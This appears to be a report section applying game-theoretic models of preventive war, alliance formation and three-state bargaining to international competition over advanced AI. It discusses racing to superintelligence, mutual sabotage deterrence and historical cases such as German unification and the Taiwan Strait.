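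The Italian outlet Key4biz, in *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, points out that the new declaration is not binding, provides no money and doesn't allocate production among its signatories. The EU had not signed when the article appeared, but an Italian newspaper expected it to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The EU had earlier expressed reservations about vague definitions and the possible effects on its freedom to regulate.

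Most of the early members seem to have already been aligned with the United States. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom have been American allies for decades, and China would have had to offer them a great deal to win them over. The auction model predicts that such countries would get little in return for their support, which is consistent with how little the declaration promises them. But the declaration also commits them to so little that even a country with a credible Chinese offer could easily sign it. The signatures are therefore hardly any evidence of what these governments would demand for a major commitment, such as cutting off a profitable trade with China or siding with the United States in a war.

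## What changes when the lead or the coalition grows quickly?

Most of the earlier calculations held capabilities fixed. When capabilities change, a settlement that looks fair today may not last, because the leader may soon be strong enough to demand better terms. The followers then have to compare fighting now with living under a stronger leader later. They may choose war even though both sides would do better with a deal that lasted.

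This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to it, each caused by a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power.

### A leader about to pull ahead

Suppose the leader has a capability of 4 and the two followers have 3 each, with m = 1. The stakes now pay out 1 every period. A share received next period is worth δ = 0.9 times the same share today, where δ is the discount factor. Today's payout is then 10% of the value of any lasting arrangement, and all future payouts together are the other 90%.

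If the followers attack together now, they have a 60% chance of winning. War costs them 0.1 a period between them, so it is worth 0.5 a period. But they expect the leader to reach 20 by the next period. Their chance of winning would then be 23% and their war payoff only 0.13, and the leader could hold them to that from then on. The most the leader can do to prevent a war is to concede everything today, which makes peace worth

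0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.22

This is less than half of the 0.5 the followers expect from war, so they fight. The war is wasteful because a permanent even split would also give the followers 0.5, and it would give the leader more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, even before costs. But once the leader grew to 20, it would have a 77% chance of winning a war and would no longer accept half.

The followers' decision depends on how far they expect the leader to grow.

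| Leader's capability next period | Followers' war payoff then | Most that peace can be worth now | Followers' choice (war now is worth 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Peace possible |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.501 | Peace just possible |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Fight |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.35 | Fight |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | Fight |

If w is the followers' war payoff now and w′ is their war payoff after the shift, peace is possible only when

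(1 − δ) + δw′ ≥ w

which means that their war payoff can fall by at most (1 − δ)(1 − w)/δ in one period. Here that is 0.056, and a leader that grows just past 5 exceeds it. In a more decisive contest, with m = 3, the limit is about 4.3.

Even when peace is possible, a leader that will reach 5 has to give up more than 99% of today's stakes to avoid an attack, while one that would stay at 4 could demand half of them. So in this model, an expected increase in the lead reduces the leader's leverage until the increase happens.

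Slower growth reduces the risk of war. The leader could grow from 4 to 20 without a war if it took at least six periods and conceded nearly everything along the way. It would accept this because the followers would gain no more in total than they could expect from fighting, and nobody would bear the losses of a war.

Much higher war costs would also prevent war. The followers would tolerate a jump to 20 only if war cost them at least 0.5 a period, five times the figure used here. Nuclear weapons could easily impose such a cost, so this kind of preventive war is much less likely against a nuclear-armed leader.

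### Who does the fighting?

So far the two followers have acted as one. But stopping the leader's growth benefits both of them, and each would prefer the other to bear the burden of doing it.

Suppose each follower bears its own war costs. The leader takes all the stakes if it wins, and if it loses, the followers share them equally, whether or not both fought. The table shows each follower's expected payoff per period when the leader is about to jump from 4 to 20.

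| | War costs each fighter 0.1 | War costs each fighter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fight | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fights alone | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Stays out while the other fights | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Neither fights, and the leader concedes everything today | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At a cost of 0.1, each follower would most like to stay out while the other fights, but would rather fight alone than let the leader pull ahead. The leader may then face only one follower, which has a 43% chance of winning, compared with 60% if both fight.

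When fighting has a cost of 0.2, each follower does better by staying out, whether or not the other fights, so neither fights. Each would get 0.10 if they fought together, twice the most either could get from peace, but neither can rely on the other to join. The leader only has to make peace slightly better for each follower than fighting alone, which takes about 14% of today's stakes per follower. It keeps the other 71% and then grows to 20 unopposed.

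Free riding would be even more tempting if a follower that stayed out could keep something after the leader won. A treaty that penalized members for staying out would help the followers, but they might not have time to negotiate one before the leader grows.

### When the coalition is the growing power

An alliance against the leader would shift power away from it, and the leader can foresee this. It might attack before the alliance is ready, for the same reason that followers might attack a leader about to grow. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why such attacks are rare. They surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of preventive strikes in anticipation of an alliance.

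Benson and Smith's model has three states. In this report's terms, the second follower is bargaining with the leader, which is the alliance's target, and the middle power shares the second follower's interests and can offer to defend it. In each period before the alliance exists, the middle power decides whether to offer it and the second follower decides whether to join, and both give up some payoff if they go ahead. The alliance then comes into force with probability r. Benson and Smith call r the speed of implementation, because allies may need time to make their equipment work together or to get a treaty through domestic politics.

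The second follower then proposes how to divide the stakes for that period, and the leader accepts or goes to war. A war that starts before the alliance is in force prevents it from forming. Once in force, the alliance lasts and permanently lowers what the leader can expect from war.

The allies can keep the peace by giving the leader more than its current war payoff while they wait. If w is now the leader's war payoff before the alliance and w′ its payoff afterwards, the share it needs in the meantime is

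w + δr(w − w′)/(1 − δ)

The second term compensates the leader for the power it expects to lose. If the formula gives more than 1, the allies can't offer enough.

With the earlier capabilities of 5, 3 and 2, m = 1, δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1 for each state, the leader's war payoff is 0.525 against the second follower alone and 0.40 against both followers. If r is 0.2, the leader needs 0.75 of the stakes until the alliance takes effect and gets 0.40 afterwards. The second follower therefore gives up a great deal now for a better position later.

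Peace is possible only if r is at most 0.42. At m = 3 the alliance takes more power from the leader, and the limit on r falls below 0.10, so the allies would have to take about ten periods on average to form the alliance without making peace impossible.

If r is above the limit, the leader attacks unless the alliance comes into force at the first attempt. The probability of war is therefore 1 − r, which is 50% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 0.9. Alliances of intermediate speed are the most dangerous. Slow ones are safe because the allies can compensate the leader, and very fast ones are fairly safe because the leader has little time to stop them.

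Benson and Smith draw three main conclusions:

- Prospective allies can use concessions to buy off a common enemy before the alliance takes effect.
- These bargains work only if the shift in power is small or slow enough, so allies often do better with a weaker or slower alliance. In the example at m = 1, and ignoring the cost of forming the alliance, the second follower would rather slow r to 0.42 than accept any speed between 0.42 and about 0.78.
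- Preventive war is rare even when the leader would want one, because the speed that makes the alliance threatening also makes it likely to be in place before the leader can attack.

Secrecy has much the same effect as speed. France and Russia negotiated for nearly three years before allying in 1894, but kept the alliance secret to avoid provoking Germany.

Their main example of a successful bargain is the unification of Germany within NATO in 1990. West Germany had the role of second follower, the United States that of middle power and the Soviet Union that of leader. The roles depend on who is allying against whom, so the United States could have the middle power's role without actually being a middle power. In February 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said that a unified Germany in NATO was incompatible with Soviet aims. He had about 400,000 troops in East Germany and could have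 refused to withdraw them.

The Western governments made the change smaller and slower. They limited NATO troops and nuclear weapons on German territory and gave Soviet forces more time to leave. Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to cap the German army at 370,000. Germany also lent the Soviet Union large sums. President George H. W. Bush had suggested early on that Kohl's "deep pockets" might help.

Both parts of the bargain fit the model, but the Soviet Union was also in serious economic trouble, and a government with poor alternatives will accept smaller concessions. The case doesn't show that similar concessions would satisfy a leader that was confident of its strength.

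Benson and Smith contrast it with Georgia in 2008. At a summit in April, NATO confirmed for the first time that Georgia would become a member and promised to revisit the question in December. Russia invaded in August. In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, who was president during the war, said that Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia had not acted. His remark supports the preventive explanation, but he made it three years after the war, and the fighting also grew out of an older conflict over separatist regions.

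Their method also applies to a leader that might have a breakthrough at any time. Suppose capabilities are again 4, 3 and 3, and the leader has a probability r of jumping to 20 in each period. The leader can offer the followers enough to keep them from attacking only if r is at most 0.15. Even at 0.10, it has to leave them 83% of the stakes until the breakthrough happens. If r is close to 1, the leader will probably have its breakthrough before the followers can attack.

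The problem is harder when both the leader and the coalition expect to grow. If the leader is about to pull ahead, the followers need to combine quickly, but a coalition that forms quickly gives the leader a reason to strike first. This limits how far alliances can serve as insurance, which Wagner considers the main reason to balance.

### Many countries with changing strength

In Krainin and Wiseman's model, a country's strength depends on what it consumes and on chance. If countries in the model are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the rest of the system.

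The example with a growing leader suggests why patience can be dangerous. A concession today can't compensate a very patient state for a permanent loss of power. If the discount factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the followers would go to war over an expected rise in the leader's capability from 4 to 4.1.

Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among less patient countries is easier to sustain when the countries are equally strong or when something preserves the existing inequalities between them. A large lead therefore need not cause war if the others are confident that it won't grow. The number of countries has no consistent effect, so adding a middle power to a rivalry between two states could make it either more or less stable.

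### Would a race for superintelligence provoke an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the preventive-war argument against racing. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument. If they are true, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it succeeded.

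They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of this only under one of three conditions. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely because of its scale. Or China might prefer not to attack because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race.

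The last condition is a problem for anyone who wants a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on making AI safe. But China would be confident of winning only if the race were close, and then neither side could slow down without risking defeat.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the leader's research, they can keep up and the lead shrinks, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Either result would reduce the leader's leverage, although theft would be less dangerous than war.

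Katzke and Futerman define a decisive advantage as one that would hold even against every plausible coalition of other states. A smaller lead would leave those states able to resist together but with less reason to attack in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise point out that a winner without a decisive advantage could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and that those nations might catch up in time.

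They also describe how the race looks to its supporters. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a race between both sides 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman prefer a different game, the trust dilemma, because they think racing alone is also dangerous. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In this game, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

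The fear of attack can turn the first game into the second. If there were more than a one in four chance that rivals would stop a state that raced alone, leaving it with 0, racing alone would be worth less on average than the 3 from mutual restraint. The exact figure means little, but the comparison shows that the disagreement is about whether a state that pulled ahead could expect to finish.

A third power makes restraint harder. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state facing one rival should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the rival will too. If it faces two rivals that decide independently, and either could spoil the result by racing, it needs at least a 33% chance of restraint from each.

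Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The country that starts the race could lose it, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the resulting AI. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

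History gives some support to these doubts. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

But Rendall and his co-authors also think governments might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip industry more likely to become a war.

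They don't think China is obviously racing yet, and they see Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the US isn't racing consistently either. But China could feel forced to race if American officials keep saying the race has begun. A leader that talks about dominance to gain leverage could therefore create the rival project it fears.

### Could one rival stop the leader?

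Preventive war takes a lot of military power, so weaker states might need a coalition to wage it, but sabotage might take less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

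Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would mean the rival could dominate them. They also think AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect, so they believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Under MAIM, a state should expect to lose its project if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable.

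The leader's advantage in an open war would then matter much less. A follower with only a 13% chance of defeating a leader of 20 could still stop it from becoming stronger. The threat could also ease the commitment problem, because followers that could prevent the leader from gaining more power wouldn't need to trust its promise not to use that power. In Krainin and Wiseman's terms, MAIM would preserve the existing inequality. The leader would keep its existing lead but could not use the prospect of superintelligence to demand more.

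It isn't clear that more rivals would make sabotage more likely. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of deciding to act, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. But they might also wait for each other to act, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping the project was worth 0.4 to every rival and that each one that acted lost 0.1 to retaliation. If all the rivals follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is 6% with two rivals and 18% with five. So a coalition might help rivals decide who should act and share the losses from retaliation.

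#### Detection

Deterrence works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. Katzke and Futerman think they probably would, because a project on this scale would be visible in its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. Hendrycks and his co-authors would add inspections, which states could demand in return for not sabotaging each other. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets.

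Seeing a data centre is easier than knowing what the AI inside it can do. A sudden improvement in software might need no new buildings. Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could make a sabotage regime more stable by being more open about their AI and reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure. The reductions would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build dangerous AI after it stopped complying. Rivals would have longer to respond, but the leader would have to give up part of its lead.

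#### Red lines

A state can stay within a limit only if it knows what the limit is. Since any one rival could act, the most nervous one would in effect set the limit for everybody, and it might attack a project that the others considered harmless. A more relaxed rival might wait too long, but this would matter only if all the rivals did.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services and use inspections to confirm the difference. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That seems doubtful when the same companies develop the most advanced models and sell them to the public. A government could struggle to tell when the next commercial model became a bid for dominance.

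#### Escalation

A state might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war, or retaliate against something other than AI. To prevent that mistake, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that rivals agree in advance on how different kinds of interference rank in severity. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that fewer people are at risk.

Making limited attacks safer could make them more common. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might be more willing to attack if it thought it could avoid nuclear retaliation. But if attacking remains very dangerous, the leader may doubt that anyone would carry out a threat to do so. Nuclear deterrence has the same difficulty, but a nuclear strike is much easier to recognise than an AI project that has gone too far.

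*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that the threat of sabotage could be enough to make countries avoid provocative projects, so nobody may have to carry it out. That would be the best outcome for the followers, since they would limit the leader without a conflict. It would last only as long as sabotage remained easier than defence, and a leader with better AI would have a strong reason to improve its defences. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use the time to agree on ways to check each other's projects.

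## Does a third party make a peaceful settlement harder to reach?

In the two-state model, the costs of war ensure that there is always a deal both states prefer to fighting, as long as they are fully informed and can keep their promises. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that such a deal may not exist among three states, even under the same conditions. That would be worse for a leader than getting a smaller share, because in these cases no concession that one state would make is enough for another.

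### Three states and one policy

In Gallop's model, states disagree about a policy that will apply to all of them. Each possible policy is a point on a line, and each state has an ideal point, the policy it likes best. A state's loss is the distance between its ideal point and the policy that results, plus its cost of war if it fights.

The game starts with a proposed policy, which always keeps the peace if any policy can. Gallop assumes this so that clumsy bargaining can't be the cause of war. Each state then accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others. If only two states are at war, the third can join or stay out. The winner sets the policy at its own ideal point, and each fighter's chance of winning is its share of the fighters' total capability, as in the contest function at m = 1. All three states know each other's capabilities, preferences and costs, and any agreement is binding.

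In Gallop's first example, the three states have equal capabilities and ideal points of 0, 0.5 and 1. Fighting subtracts 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1 from their respective payoffs.

Suppose state 1 attacks state 2 and state 3 stays out. The policy will end up at 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so state 1 expects it to be 0.25 from its ideal point. The war cost of 0.125 raises state 1's expected loss to 0.375, so it will accept no policy above 0.375. If state 3 attacks state 1 instead, the policy will end up at 0 or 1. State 3 expects a distance of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, so it will accept nothing below 0.4. Because this is above state 1's limit, no policy is acceptable to both states.

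This can't happen with only two states, because both compare a deal with the same war. If state 1 could fight only state 3, it would accept any policy up to 0.625, and the two states' acceptable policies would overlap by 0.225, the sum of their war costs. But state 1 can also fight state 2, which is less dangerous because even defeat would leave the policy at 0.5, so it is less willing to compromise with state 3.

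State 3 can solve the problem by being ready to intervene. If it stayed out of a war between the other two, it would expect to end up 0.75 from its ideal point. If it joined, its expected loss would be 0.6, including the cost of fighting, so it would join. State 1 would expect to lose 0.625 in a three-way war, so it would accept any policy up to that point. Policies between 0.4 and 0.625 become possible, the same range states 1 and 3 would have had without state 2. State 1 would also join a war between states 2 and 3. Without that threat, state 3 would hold out for at least 0.65, which is more than state 1 would accept.

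Gallop thinks the Taiwan Strait works this way. If China expected the United States to stay out, it would rather attack than accept any policy acceptable to Taiwan and the United States. Because it expects the United States to intervene, it tolerates a moderate policy.

Intervention doesn't always help. In Gallop's second example, state 2 has a capability of 3 and the other two states have 1 each. The states' ideal points are 0, 0.1 and 1, and their war costs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1.

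| Example | If state 1 attacks state 2 | Most that state 1 accepts | Least that state 3 accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | State 3 stays out | 0.375 | 0.40 | No |
| First | State 3 joins | 0.625 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Second | State 3 stays out | 0.175 | 0.40 | No |
| Second | State 3 joins | 0.36 | 0.40 | No |

State 3 would still join the war in the second example, but the prospect deters state 1 much less because the strongest state wants nearly the same policy as state 1 and would have a 60% chance of winning a three-way war. Gallop's historical example of failed deterrence is Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. No compromise over Lebanon's government could satisfy both Israel and Syria, and Syria could neither deter the invasion nor ignore it.

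In these examples each state fights for itself, but Gallop also considers alliances that make their members stronger than they would be separately. By the same arithmetic, a deal becomes possible in the second example if state 3's alliance with state 2 cuts state 1's chance of winning from 20% to about 13%. Gallop finds that effective alliances make war less likely but larger when it happens. But small advantages don't change the main result, and real alliances may have none. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that a coalition's power isn't the sum of its members' power, because partners free ride and compete with each other.

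Gallop's result also changes the role of information. In Fearon's account, better information about the other side helps states find a deal. If no deal exists, a mistake might be the only way to keep the peace, for instance if state 1 overestimated state 3's strength and so accepted a policy it would otherwise have fought over.

### How common is the problem?

Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of capabilities, ideal points and war costs to see when war occurs. It occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. That share depends on which combinations Gallop included, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes between three states end in war. It is more useful to compare how often war occurs in different kinds of combination.

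War was more common when the ideal points were further apart, with a small exception in the middle of the range, where moving them further apart sometimes made war less likely. Gallop suggests this happened because a state that had been almost willing to intervene became willing, which deterred an attack.

War was less common when capabilities were unequal. A large lead could therefore make a settlement easier to reach, even if the others liked the terms less. But inequality didn't prevent war in the second example, where one state was three times as strong as either of the others, so the risk of war also depends on which state is strong and what policy it wants.

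Gallop also reports that real militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force, were more likely to become wars when they had more than two participants. The probability was 0.15, compared with 0.02 for disputes with only two. For disputes with exactly three, it was about 0.1.

These figures can't show that additional participants cause war. A dispute that is already turning into a war can draw in neighbours and allies, so the war may explain the number of participants. Important disputes are also more likely to attract other states and to end in fighting. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare disputes that were equally serious before a third state joined.

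### Is an AI settlement a policy or a prize?

Gallop's result depends on what the states are bargaining over. Gallop finds that three states dividing something each can keep for itself, such as territory or money, always have a deal they all prefer to war if they are fully informed and can keep their promises. Krainin's three players also avoid war.

Dividing the stakes in proportion to capabilities can remove the incentive to fight. Suppose the leader, the second follower and the middle power have capabilities of 5, 3 and 2, and hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the stakes. If a war puts only the two fighters' shares at risk, the leader and the second follower would fight over a combined 0.8. At m = 1, the leader has a 62.5% chance of winning, so its expected share is 0.5. It already has that share without the costs of war. The same is true for every other pair.

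The word "always" needs some care, though, because in the earlier case of 45, 30 and 25, no division was safe unless war was costly enough. In that case, any two states could make a binding deal to attack the third. Gallop's states don't make such deals, and their contest is much less decisive.

A halt to the development of superintelligence looks more like a shared policy. Governments could make it stricter or looser, but superintelligence would exist either for every state or for none. Tax revenue from AI companies is much easier to divide. So are chips and access to models, although these also add to a state's power and so affect later bargaining. Limits on each country's computing capacity fall in between, because countries could have different limits but each would be affected by what its rivals did under theirs.

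Suppose three powers disagree over a halt, where 0 is a complete halt and 1 is no restrictions. The middle power wants 0, as it might if it followed the advice of Conjecture's researchers, while the second follower wants 0.5 and the leader wants 1. Their capabilities are 2, 3 and 5 respectively, and each has a war cost of 0.1.

If only the leader and the middle power were involved, the middle power would accept a policy as loose as 0.81. Adding the second follower lowers that limit to 0.75 if a war between any two of the states would draw in the third. The leader would insist on at least 0.55, so a deal is still possible. But if each state could count on the third to stay out, the middle power would accept nothing looser than 0.40 and the leader would insist on at least 0.71, so the second follower's presence would rule out a deal.

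The states keep the peace here because they all expect the same general war if they don't reach a deal. Every state prefers a settlement at 0.65, the average policy it would expect from that war, to fighting it.

In Gallop's model, the winner of a war sets the policy for everyone, including a state that stayed out. This is hard to believe when the policy is a halt, because a middle power that had defeated the second follower would still have no way to shut down the leader's data centres. The assumption is more plausible when the policy depends on what happens in one place. Gallop's examples include Iran's nuclear programme and Pakistan's cooperation with the United States against terrorism. In AI, control over Taiwan's chip factories might be such a case.

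Payments can also give states something to divide in a dispute over policy. In the first of Gallop's examples, state 2 has a war cost of 0.5 and badly wants peace. Even if nobody could count on intervention, the three states could agree on a policy of 0.37, with state 2 giving state 3 something worth 0.29. Each would then lose less than by attacking. An AI settlement that combined limits on development with a share of the revenue might therefore be easier to reach than one with limits alone. The states would still have to trust that the payments would continue.

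### When one war leads to another

Even when states can divide what they dispute, a third party can turn a war between two of them into a larger one. Nakao's *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (2020) studies a central state that bargains separately with one state to its west and another to its east. If the two disputes don't affect each other and all three states are fully informed, both disputes end peacefully.

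But suppose the leader is in the centre, with the middle power to its west and the second follower to its east. It has 2 units of capability facing the middle power's 2, and 3 facing the second follower's 3. The leader doesn't know how much a war would harm the middle power, offers it too little and has to fight. If the leader wins, it can turn all 5 units against the second follower, whose chance of winning would fall from 50% to 38%. If the leader loses and the defeat also reduces its eastern force to 2.5 units, the second follower's chance would rise to 55%.

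Each result in the west is equally likely, so the second follower's chance of winning would average 46% if it waited. It does better by attacking at once, while its chance is still 50%. The leader and the second follower go to war even though neither has misjudged the other. Nakao sees this pattern in the Napoleonic Wars, when Russia challenged France while French forces were occupied in Spain and Portugal.

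The leader may also provoke the first war on purpose. In a second version of Nakao's model, the central state can make the western state an offer so poor that the western state will fight. The central state hopes to win quickly and then move its forces east. This resembles Germany's attack on France in 1914, before Russia was ready.

In the example, a war in the west would raise the leader's average chance in the east only from 50% to 54%, and the leader would give up what it could have saved by settling in the west. If the western stakes are worth 1 and war there costs each side 0.1, the eastern stakes would have to be worth more than about 5 to justify the attack, even if the western war was certain to end quickly. This uses Nakao's simplest assumption, that the eastern state's war costs are equally likely to take any value within a range. A leader would be more tempted to attack if one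 rival was weak and the dispute with the other was far more important.

### Do allies restrain each other or make each other bolder?

A third state can also affect a negotiation by what it promises or advises. In Fang, Johnson and Leeds's *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), one state makes a demand of another that has an ally. The alliance affects how much the first state demands, and the ally can advise its partner to give way, which the partner may do if it values the alliance highly. *To Concede or to Resist?* reports statistical evidence that allies deter challengers and restrain their partners.

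A promise of help can embolden the partner. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, compare an alliance to insurance. Just as insured drivers may take less care, a state that expects aid may fight when it would otherwise have given in. This effect, which economists call moral hazard, can make war more likely, but it can also prevent a challenge.

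Suppose a leader would gain 0.7 if its target gave in to a threat, but would lose 0.1 on average if the target fought. If the target fights 30% of the time, the threat is worth 0.46 to the leader. If an ally's promise of aid raises that to 90%, the threat is worth −0.02, so the leader leaves the target alone and the ally never has to provide the aid.

This works only if the leader prefers no war to a war that is certain to happen. Benson and colleagues find that if the leader gains from fighting, aid only makes the target fight more often. In the main version of their model, two states that both face such a challenger gain nothing from an alliance, so they don't form one. If aid can deter attacks on only one of them, that state will promise the other real help in return for a promise it never expects to use.

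The leader of 5 in the earlier examples profits from war against either follower alone if its war cost is 0.1 and it starts with none of the disputed stakes. Its war cost would have to exceed 0.625 before promises of aid to the second follower could deter it in this way, and 0.71 in the case of the middle power. Nuclear weapons could make war that costly. Alliances are easier to form when aid improves a target's chance of winning instead of only compensating it for the costs of fighting.

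The danger of making an ally bolder can also make a promise to support it believable. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager, 2015) considers a third party that can privately tell both sides in a dispute that it will support the weaker one, its protégé. The other side can have reason to believe this promise even though it is only talk. If the protégé believes it, the protégé will demand more and risk a war. A third party that doesn't intend to fight would then see its protégé fight alone, so it has a reason not to make the promise.

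The numbers below are Trager's illustrative values, except for the protégé's 30% chance of winning alone. The protégé now has 0.7 of the stakes and would have a 75% chance of winning if the third party joined the fight. If the third party promises support, the protégé demands everything. The opponent then fights if resolute and gives in otherwise. The third party cares about the protégé's share as much as the protégé does. If it is willing to fight, it would lose 0.2 by doing so.

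| Chance that the opponent is resolute | Value to the third party of a false promise | Value of a sincere promise | Value of saying nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 | Bluffing pays, so nobody believes the promise |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Only a sincere third party promises support |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | Nobody promises support |

The promise conveys information only in the middle row, where it is dangerous enough to discourage bluffing but not so dangerous that a sincere supporter stays silent. The third party also has to be strong enough to encourage its protégé, but not so strong that the opponent would always give in, which would make bluffing safe. A more powerful supporter can therefore make war more likely, because others can no longer learn from what it says. A leader far ahead in AI might have this problem when it promises to protect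 a middle power.

Trager applies the argument to Taiwan. If the United States privately supported Taiwanese independence, Taiwan would be more likely to take steps towards it, and China would be more likely to attack. Chinese officials would therefore be right to take even a private American commitment seriously.

Feng (2025), in *How does uncertainty over a critical asset...*, adds Taiwan's chip industry to a similar model. If nobody knows how much the industry will matter for AI, a war involving China, Taiwan and the United States becomes more likely as the industry's expected importance grows. But when the stakes are extremely high, China avoids risking war because it would have too much to lose. If only Taiwan knows the industry's importance, it has an incentive to reject low offers and draw the United States into the war. This is an undergraduate thesis, so it is fairly weak evidence,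 but it shows that the industry could make China either more aggressive or more cautious.

A state may even fight a rival to gain an ally. In Yoder and Cohen's *Fighting to Be Friends* (2025), a powerful state is unsure whether a possible ally would support it later. The possible ally can prove its reliability by rejecting an offer from their common rival and fighting. If the alliance is valuable enough, the possible ally will reject every offer the rival is willing to make. War can happen even when the two combatants know everything about each other, because the fighting is meant to convince the powerful state.

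Their main example is China's entry into the Korean War. Stalin doubted that Mao would stand up to the United States, and treated Korea as a test before committing substantial aid. China wanted Soviet support, but it also feared American troops near its border. Yoder and Cohen argue that the wish for Soviet support helps explain why Mao approved North Korea's invasion before American forces were anywhere near China, and why he later refused for months to negotiate.

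The same motive can make a state more accommodating if the third party is a friend of its future ally. Australia feared a revival of Japanese power after the Second World War, but in 1951 it accepted a peace settlement that was generous to Japan. This helped persuade the United States that Australia shared its priorities, and the two countries agreed to an alliance that summer.

Middle powers that want access to American AI could face similar tests of loyalty. The State Department's draft letter to its AI partners would give them a reason to refuse Chinese offers they might otherwise accept. They would probably show their loyalty through export controls or by leaving Chinese-led organisations, which is far less dangerous than sending an army to Korea. But each refusal would remove a compromise that China and the middle power could have reached on their own.

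## Have weaker states allied against leading states in the past?

European great powers have often allied against a land power that came close to dominating the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. No military coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

### Land powers and sea powers

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson have compared land and sea powers, and their 2005 study covers Europe from 1495 to 1999. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) reports their conclusion that other great powers reacted against a continental state once it held about a third of the system's military resources. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson add that great powers did not systematically balance against weaker leading land powers.

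In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found a different pattern at sea than on land. The more power the leading naval state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. Alliances with that state were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what the two kinds of leader want. A land power may want its neighbours' territory, while a sea power is more interested in access to markets. In a passage that Fiammenghi quotes, they write that the threat from dominant continental powers "derives from who they are", while the threat from dominant global powers "derives from what they do". States sometimes balance against a sea power, but usually because of a specific threat it has made.

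Fiammenghi objects to some of the naval cases. Levy and Thompson treat Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers in their day, but neither was close to dominating the others, so a coalition against either would have been odd. This objection is weaker for nineteenth-century Britain, and Fiammenghi's own account of Britain fits the naval pattern fairly well. Britain had too small an army for a war of conquest in Europe, and at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 it strengthened its position at sea instead of taking European territory. It could then side with France against Russia in the 1830s and with Russia against France in 1840.

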